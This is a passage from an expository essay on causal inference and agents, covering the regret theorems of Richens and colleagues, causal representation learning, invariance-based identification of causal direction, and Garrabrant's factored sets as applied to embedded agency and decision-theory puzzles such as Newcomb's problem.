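| All patients, if doctors treated everyone or no one | 70% | 55% |

A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone would fit the log and make treatment look harmful. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this gap between observed and interventional probabilities as the reason to represent hidden confounders explicitly. It also notes that a change of environment can expose a false cause. In its example, a driving system that relies on the colour of the sky fails in overcast Seattle, although the roads and traffic rules work as before.

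None of this is available in a single table of undated observations, so only a preference for some mechanisms over others can favour one causal direction. A neural network may have such a preference built in if it learns simple functions more easily than complicated ones. It would then resemble the description-length methods, whose accuracy varies greatly between collections of variable pairs.

### What a robust agent must have learned

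In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its environment changes.

Suppose a company has a shop in every town, and each shop stocks either heaters or fans. A shop earns 1 if it has heaters in a cold town or fans in a warm one, and 0 otherwise. The manager chooses the stock without seeing the towns, but knows what change has taken place. The manager's *regret* is the best possible expected earnings minus the expected earnings of the manager's choice.

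| Change | Cold towns if altitude causes temperature | Best stock | Cold towns if temperature causes altitude | Best stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Fans | 45% | Fans |
| All towns moved to high ground | 75% | Heaters | 45% | Fans |
| All towns moved to low ground | 25% | Fans | 45% | Fans |

A manager with no regret must therefore act differently in the two worlds. The proof also shows how to recover the probabilities from the manager's choices. Suppose each town moves to high ground with probability q and is otherwise heated until it is warm. If altitude causes temperature, a fraction 0.75q of the towns will be cold, so the best stock switches from fans to heaters at q = 2/3, where half the towns are cold. An observer who sees only the manager's choices can find this switch and divide one half by 2/3 to get 75%, the probability that a town on high ground is cold.

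For low ground, the observer mixes the move with cooling instead of heating. The share of cold towns is then 0.25q + (1 − q), and the switch at q = 2/3 gives 25%. Because the two moves lead to different temperatures, altitude must cause temperature. Applying the same procedure to the towns as they are gives 45% cold. If s is the share of high towns, solving 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.45 gives s = 0.40.

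With more variables, the proof begins with the direct causes of the payoff and works upstream. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a LessWrong post, describes the intuition as an induction: to control the payoff despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the payoff's causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on.

The theorem has these assumptions:

- The agent has low regret after every *local* change, which replaces a variable's value by some function of that value, and after every random mixture of local changes.
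- The agent's decision affects the payoff but none of the environment variables that influence the payoff.
- No single decision rule is best for every distribution of the environment.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

If regret is zero, the choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the payoff, except in finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff varies but never its average, so no choice would depend on it. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. If the manager can lose up to 0.05 per shop, the first switch may come anywhere between q = 0.63 and q = 0.70, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 71% to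 79%. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret. They tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables to measure how errors in the graph depend on regret.

These changes count as interventions because each one alters how a single variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. For example, moving the towns does not alter how air cools with height. Allowing only local changes avoids assuming the causal direction, since an instruction such as "set the temperature according to the altitude" would create a cycle if temperature were a cause of altitude. Some changes in data are not interventions on the variables, such as using only the towns in the skiing guide, which selects towns without altering any.

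None of this extracts causal direction from observation alone. Richens and Everitt conclude that if an agent's training data reveal only the joint distribution of two variables, the agent cannot be robust to all these changes unless a further assumption, such as additive noise, makes the direction identifiable.

The premise is also very strong, because an agent that chooses well after every possible intervention already has the answers to many causal questions in its choices. Surprisingly, a single decision reveals so much, including relations between variables that the agent never sees. But the theorem shows only that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from the choices, so the agent need not store anything resembling a graph.

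The second assumption excludes most robots and game players, whose actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be dropped, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later extension to such cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts their definition of an agent as a map from interventions to policies.

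### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the complete current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. For any goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

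The proof turns goals into bets. Suppose turning a stiff valve opens it 20% of the time. The agent's goal is to turn the valve 50 times and to predict, by its first action, whether it will open at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent predicts "more than k" for k up to 9 and "at most k" from 10 onwards, because the chance of at most 9 openings is 44% and the chance of at most 10 is 58%. The switch at 10 out of 50 reveals the 20%. In general, one can recover each transition probability p with an error of at most

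√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty turns correspond to n = 101, so if δ is 10%, the error for the valve is at most 0.06. The bound shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is only good at goals about the next step, its behaviour may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on the results of random actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low.

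Since the agent chooses its actions and the states come in order, the recovered model contains some causal information, but it doesn't give the causal direction between variables that change in the same time step. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp brighter and a room warmer by the next time step. To plan, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of brightness and warmth after a press. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp warmed the room unless the environment changes, for example if someone fits a bulb that gives off no heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If the agent also knew that the button acts directly on the lamp alone, a warmer room after a press would show that the lamp heats it.

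The 2025 theorem assumes that agents never randomise and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though for agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, with an error that shrinks roughly like (log n)/n.

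Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent has low average regret over the bets. On a bet with odds of 75 to 25, an agent that falls 2% short of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side at most 3% of the time, so its choices are informative even if it randomises. When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi no longer recovers the transition probabilities, but proves that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

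Nayebi also states that even the exact probabilities of what follows each action do not answer counterfactual questions. If two keys each open a lock half the time, we can't tell from these probabilities whether the second key would have worked on an occasion when the first failed. The direction between simultaneous variables also remains undetermined, as in the 2025 theorem.

### Finding the variables

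The discussion so far has assumed that the variables are given. But a camera records pixels, and causal variables such as the positions of objects are functions of many pixels. *Causal representation learning* tries to learn these variables and the relations between them from the raw data. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, factored spaces can represent such functions as variables, but a learner still has to find them.

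Even the simplest version of the problem has no unique solution. Suppose a camera films a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions vary independently, each with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1. A network compresses each frame into two numbers from which it can redraw the frame, and we want those numbers to be the two positions. Recovering them is a case of *nonlinear independent component analysis*, which recovers independent sources from an unknown, possibly nonlinear mixture.

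Suppose each position is rotated about the centre by an angle equal to its distance from the centre, which turns straight lines through the centre into spirals. The Gaussian cloud is round, so each ring of equally likely positions rotates onto itself and the distribution doesn't change. The two new coordinates are still independent Gaussians, and the network can redraw each frame from them just as well. But changing only one of them would move the ball along a curve.

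Non-Gaussian sources help in LiNGAM but not here, because one can stretch each source separately until it is Gaussian, apply the rotation, and undo the stretching. LiNGAM rules this out by allowing only linear mixtures.

A second environment can show that the spiral coordinates are not the true ones. If the ball moves more widely from side to side, the cloud becomes elongated, and the same rotation bends it into a shape in which the two spiral coordinates depend on each other, while the true positions remain independent. For general mixtures, however, the number of environments that such proofs require usually grows with the number of sources. Other work restores identifiability by using the way sources depend on their own past.

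### Direction from three environments

Finding the graph is easier if the variables are already known. Montagna (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* that a base environment and two others can be enough to identify a graph of any size, with almost any smooth mechanisms. The mechanisms must be invertible and the same in every environment. There must be no hidden common causes, and the noise terms must be Gaussian, with only their scales allowed to change between environments.

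For example, the linear Gaussian pair from the first section, E = 4C + N, fits equally well in both directions in a single environment. Suppose the variances of C and N change as follows.

| | Base | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of C | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Variance of N | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Slope when predicting E from C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slope when predicting C from E | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.050 |

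Only the forward slope stays the same in all three environments, so they can share only the forward mechanism. For a linear pair, one extra environment would be enough. Unknown curved mechanisms need two because they stretch the joint density by an unknown amount. That amount is the same in every environment, so Montagna removes it by subtraction, leaving two differences between the three environments to compare.

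What one subtracts is the curvature of the log-density, its matrix of second derivatives, at the point where every noise term equals its mean. For the linear pair, the differences between the base and the other environments are

| | Entry for C | Mixed entry | Entry for E | Mixed ÷ E | Mixed ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | −15.75 | 3.75 | −0.94 | −4 | −0.24 |
| Environment 2 | −12 | 3.75 | −0.94 | −4 | −0.31 |

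If C causes E, the mixed entry divided by the entry for E must be the same in both differences, and it is. If E caused C, the mixed entry divided by the entry for C would have to be the same in both. A single difference could fit either direction.

The changes must also be different enough. If each environment had multiplied both variances by the same factor, the backward slope would also have been constant, so the direction would have remained unknown.

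Montagna tested an algorithm based on the proof on simulated pairs of variables, with 2,000 observations per environment and 50 runs per setting. The data included linear Gaussian relations and three kinds of curved relation that fit neither a location-scale nor a post-nonlinear model. With three environments, the average error was close to zero for every relation, and using six or nine did not reliably reduce it. For linear Gaussian graphs, the algorithm could recover the causal order of up to 50 variables. For curved relations, its accuracy fell quickly as variables were added, and the experiments stopped at five. Montagna notes that this is a general problem, as an earlier method failed to produce any causal order in 40% of runs with five variables.

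There were no tests on real data, partly because few datasets combine several environments with a known causal graph. Using the result requires knowing which observations came from which environment and that the mechanisms stayed the same. A learner that merges its data into one training set discards the information about which environment each observation came from.

### Does the causal model adapt faster?

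How quickly a model adapts to a changed environment might also reveal causal direction. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They fit one model for each direction, train both on a few data points from the changed environment, and favour the direction whose model adapts faster. They reason that a change usually affects few mechanisms, so the causal model should have less to relearn.

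The two countries from the discussion of cause and mechanism fit this description, because the altitude-first model has one number to relearn and the temperature-first model has three.

In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol and colleagues (2021) argue that how fast a model adapts depends on how far its parameters have to move, not just on how many must change. They found that the causal direction has a large advantage when the change is to the cause, but the wrong direction can adapt faster when the change is to the effect.

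We can show both results with the towns. We describe each probability by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and measure the straight-line distance between a model's old and new parameters.

| Change | Altitude-first model | Temperature-first model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of towns are high instead of 40% | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 90% of towns are warm, whatever their altitude | 3.47 | 2.53 |

In the second row, the altitude-first model has to learn the new share of warm towns separately for high and low towns, while the temperature-first model learns it once. Adaptation speed is therefore a useful clue to causal direction if one knows that the change affected the cause, but knowing this requires knowing which variable is the cause.

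### Recalled facts and inferred direction

Some trained networks contain more than surface correlations. In a 2022 experiment that Richens and Everitt discuss, Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in the training data. This shows that the predictions depend on the represented board. It does not test whether the network could find the causal direction between two variables, because the rules and the order of the moves already determine how moves and boards are related. Richens and colleagues add that requiring an agent to respond correctly to such edits comes close to assuming it has a causal world model.

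Language models can also answer causal questions from memory. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 named the correct cause in 97% of the Tübingen pairs, using the names of the variables and not the measurements. People had used the same kind of background knowledge to label most of the pairs, and both the pairs and their labels were on the internet before OpenAI trained the model. The score therefore measures how well a model can use what people have written about variables such as altitude and temperature. That is often what a user needs, but it is no evidence that the model can find causal direction in new data.

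Jin and colleagues removed the background knowledge in another 2023 test, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* They described correlations and independences among variables with names like A, B and C, and asked whether a causal claim followed. A typical problem has the same logic as the flat battery and the broken starter. The 17 language models they tested scored close to chance. Further training raised the scores, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problems. Those models are far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

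A current model that can write and run code could apply the PC algorithm to such a problem, or SLOPE to two unlabelled columns. Its answers would then be inferred from the data, with the error rates of those methods. To separate recall from inference, one could give a model real measurements with the column names swapped. If the model still named the column labelled "altitude" as the cause, it would be relying on the label.

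## What does factored-set time offer an agent that is part of its world?

The regret theorems treat an agent's choices as inputs to an environment outside the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when the agent is a physical part of that environment. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in mind. Emmy has no clear boundary separating her from her surroundings, is too small to store a complete model of the world, can study and alter herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. *Embedded agency* is the study of agents like Emmy.

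A fixed list of variables works badly for an agent that is part of its world. Emmy's world may contain copies, simulations or forecasts of her choices, and some of these are exact functions of others, which causal graphs handle poorly. Forecasts can also change what they describe. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone maps a road that is still under construction. The builders look at the map and deliberately build the road differently, so no map they see can be accurate.

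Garrabrant suggests several ways factored sets might help such an agent, but warns that this part is "much more speculative than the rest of the paper". The paper gives exact definitions of observation and well-defined counterfactuals, both based on structural independence (dependence on separate factors). Structural independence has a proven link to probability, but the paper does not prove that an agent using these definitions would choose well. The ideas about causal loops and the order of logical statements are still too imprecise to prove anything about.

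### Observing an event

Someone who sees rain can usually plan for rain and ignore what would have happened on a dry day. Garrabrant defines observation by when this shortcut is safe. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. A *observes* E with respect to W if

1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens, and
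2. A is structurally independent of W given that E does not happen.

For example, let A be whether a walker would take an umbrella on seeing rain. A observes the rain because the choice does not affect the weather and makes no difference on dry days. If the walker has to pack the night before, the second condition fails, because the choice then determines whether they carry an umbrella on dry days.

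An agent observes a whole variable if we can divide the agent's choice into parts, one for each value of the variable, so that each part matters only when that value occurs. The walker's choice divides into a plan for rain and a plan for dry weather.

The definition describes what an agent can safely assume rather than what it knows, so it doesn't require any information to reach the agent. For example, someone who flips a light switch and cares only about the light counts as observing that the power is on, because flipping the switch can't affect the power supply and changes nothing if the power is off.

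### Two puzzles about prediction

In *Newcomb's problem*, a very good predictor offers someone two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. In Gary Drescher's transparent version, the person can see into both boxes before choosing. Let A be what the person would do if they saw that the second box was full, and suppose the predictor fills it only if they would then leave the $1,000 behind.

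A person who would take both boxes never sees a full box and leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, even though taking both seems to gain $1,000 once the million is visible. The first condition fails because the contents of the box depend on A. With a perfect predictor, the second condition holds because only one choice is compatible with an empty box.

*Counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, violates the second condition instead. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks a person for $100. On heads, it pays them $10,000 if it predicts that they would have paid on tails. The person's choice about whether to pay can't affect the coin, but it affects how much they receive when the coin lands heads.

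Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game in which the predictor is a sensible opponent. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so he states a probability of 1 and she loses a dollar.

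| Policy | Tails, or low card | Heads, or high card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show a low card | 0 | −$1 | −$0.50 |
| Hide a low card | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

Someone who looks only at the first column of results would refuse to pay and would show the card, and both policies are worse on average. The definition correctly identifies these as cases where the agent can't ignore the other column, but it doesn't provide a way to choose. *Updateless decision theory* provides one, which is to do whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

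Garrabrant takes the first condition to mean that the choice can't affect the event, but structural independence is stronger than that. Suppose an oncoming migraine makes people crave chocolate before it gives them a headache. Eating chocolate and having a headache then share a factor, so the first condition fails even if chocolate has no effect on headaches. The condition holds if the choice, A, is instead how the person responds to a craving. So whether someone observes the headache depends on how the choice is described.

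### When "what if" has an answer

An agent also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. In a factored set, one can change the values of some factors in the actual outcome and keep the rest. If one coin landed heads and a second landed tails, changing the second gives two heads. But it is unclear what would have happened if the coins had matched, because both could have been heads or both tails.

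Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value determines every factor in its history. The first coin is counterfactable, but the match is not. A weaker version requires a definite answer only about W, the variable one cares about. X is counterfactable *relative to* W if, once X is known, the factors in X's history are structurally independent of W. In the two-particle gas, a mean energy of 1/2 doesn't determine which particle has the energy. So "What if the mean had been 1/2?" has no definite answer for the first particle, but it does for the thermometer, which responds only to the mean.

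Newcomb's problem shows why this matters for decisions. Suppose the predictor reads the person's disposition, and the person acts on it except for a rare slip. Both the disposition and the slip are factors. If someone took only the large box and got the million, there are two ways in which they could have taken both:

- With a different disposition, they would have found the large box empty and got $1,000.
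- With the same disposition and a slip, they would have got $1,001,000.

*Evidential decision theory* judges an act by what one would expect on learning that it had happened. Because slips are rare, it gives most weight to the first possibility and recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by the effects of setting it without changing its causes. This corresponds to a slip, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. If an act is counterfactable, learning of it and setting it have the same result, so the two theories agree. In this model, they disagree because the question leaves out a relevant detail.

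An agent could try to learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally acting at random, but it would learn only what happens when it acts out of character. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may fail to predict a random theft, which would then do the candidate little harm, but would not hire the kind of person who steals.

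The histories of real events are also enormous. A snowstorm last night depends on days of weather over a wide area, so knowing that it happened leaves nearly all of those factors undetermined. An agent can make the problem smaller by treating earlier events as known, or by asking only about a coarse description of the world, but it still has to decide which details matter.

A more basic difficulty is that the factored set must already contain outcomes in which the agent acts differently. Demski and Garrabrant's *five-and-ten problem* shows how hard it can be for an agent to find these outcomes. A program with access to its own source code can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 gives more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

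If the program could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By *Löb's theorem*, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Making the choice a separate factor avoids this, but only because someone outside the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world.

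### Untangling causal loops

Agents seem to create loops in time. A Go player chooses a move because of what it will lead to, yet the move comes before its consequences. *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, proposes to remove such loops by distinguishing the forecast from the full outcome. The forecast, which is a coarser version of the outcome, comes first, followed by the choice and then the full outcome.

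For example, suppose someone has dinner whenever they are hungry, chooses a shop by taste and buys whatever is in stock.

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a dinner | Hunger |
| Which shop they drive to, if any | Hunger, taste |
| Exactly what they eat, if anything | Hunger, taste, stock |

Whether a person has dinner is a function of what they eat, but in structural time it comes strictly before the drive to the shop, which comes strictly before the exact meal. The person can therefore drive to the shop because there will be a dinner, without creating a loop.

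In a causal graph, the arrow would instead run from the detailed meal to the coarse fact, because the fact is an exact function of the meal. MIRI considers putting the coarse fact first, but one could then add a second copy of it after the meal, and nothing in the data would distinguish the two copies. In a factored set, variables that carry the same information have the same history, so both copies would have the same position in the order.

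This works only if the forecast is right. If the shops sometimes close without warning, whether there is a dinner also depends on the closures and no longer comes before the drive. The person's expectation can still come before the drive, but then it isn't a coarser version of what happens. Filan raises this objection in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, and Garrabrant replies that a high-level model can treat a reliable forecast as exact even when the physical details differ. That may be enough for Newcomb's predictor, but most decisions involve uncertainty. Agents also forecast the results of options they don't take, and what the other shop would have offered isn't a function of the dinner that took place.

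A more complicated loop arises when two computer programs play a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If they could prove that both cooperate, both would, and by Löb's theorem this means they can prove it. Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's. MIRI's solution puts the abstract proof before the two programs' actual runs. The essay does not construct a factored set for this case, and in a later paper Garrabrant says only that factored sets "possibly" provide the tools.

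Garrabrant thinks some versions of Newcomb's problem contain no loop. If the predictor is perfect and the person can't see its prediction, a single fact about what the person does determines both the box's contents and the choice. The resulting order only differs from clock order. A loop can arise when the person can partly simulate the predictor and so learn about their own choice. They can't simulate every step of their own reasoning as part of that reasoning, so the forecast has to be less detailed. But even a one-word forecast is impossible if the person always does the opposite of what they are told.

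### Order among logical statements

If a program's choice follows from its code, then "this program takes one box" is a mathematical fact, and both the predictor's forecast and the program's action depend on it. Garrabrant hoped to use logical induction to infer an order among mathematical facts, and an agent could therefore benefit from knowing that order. Causal graphs were unsuitable because many statements determine others. Factored sets allow statements to determine one another, but Garrabrant calls them "still far from ready", mainly because they can't handle four equally likely outcomes.

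In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests adding symmetries to a factored set, meaning rules for which factors or values one can swap. For instance, if one can swap any two of five coins, all five must have the same chance of heads. The structure would then require the equal probabilities, which would otherwise be a coincidence. Garrabrant had no theorem for such sets and did not know how inference with them would work.

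### Agents, subagents and later work

Before factored sets, Garrabrant developed *Cartesian frames*. A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each possible state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. A factored set with two factors and a function to worlds contains the same information, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent. The factored set also has an order in time, which Garrabrant thinks Cartesian frames mostly don't capture.

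For factored sets, Garrabrant defines a subagent as a part C of a team D that is structurally independent of the world W once D's output is known. For example, a committee member is a subagent if their arguments reach the outside world only through the committee's decisions. But swapping C and W leaves the condition unchanged, so it doesn't identify which of them is the agent and would equally make the world a subagent of the committee.

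Garrabrant told Filan that factored sets had made it more confusing to define an agent. The earlier idea was that agency is a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's model of the future. If a better account of time removes this loop, that description no longer works. One hope is that agents are systems in which different orders conflict. Garrabrant defines *conditional time* by comparing histories given an event, and this can reverse an order. Let Y be whether at least one of two coins lands heads. The second coin is strictly before Y, but given that the first coin landed heads, Y is certain, so it comes strictly before the second coin. Garrabrant leaves open whether conditional time has any philosophical importance.

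In *Finite Factored Sets*, the introduction to his online series, Garrabrant promised further writing on embedded agency. LessWrong, the forum that published the series, has a topic page of the same name that lists his later post *Counterfactability* and other people's explanations and reformulations of the theory.

The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues returns to agents only in its closing discussion. It suggests that a theory of causes across levels of abstraction could help describe systems whose models of their actions' consequences cause those actions. It also mentions language models that can be described as thinking about their own thinking, so that a summary of a thought influences the thought itself. Such systems may not have separate levels of abstraction. The paper labels its remarks on self-reference as speculative and does not model any such system.
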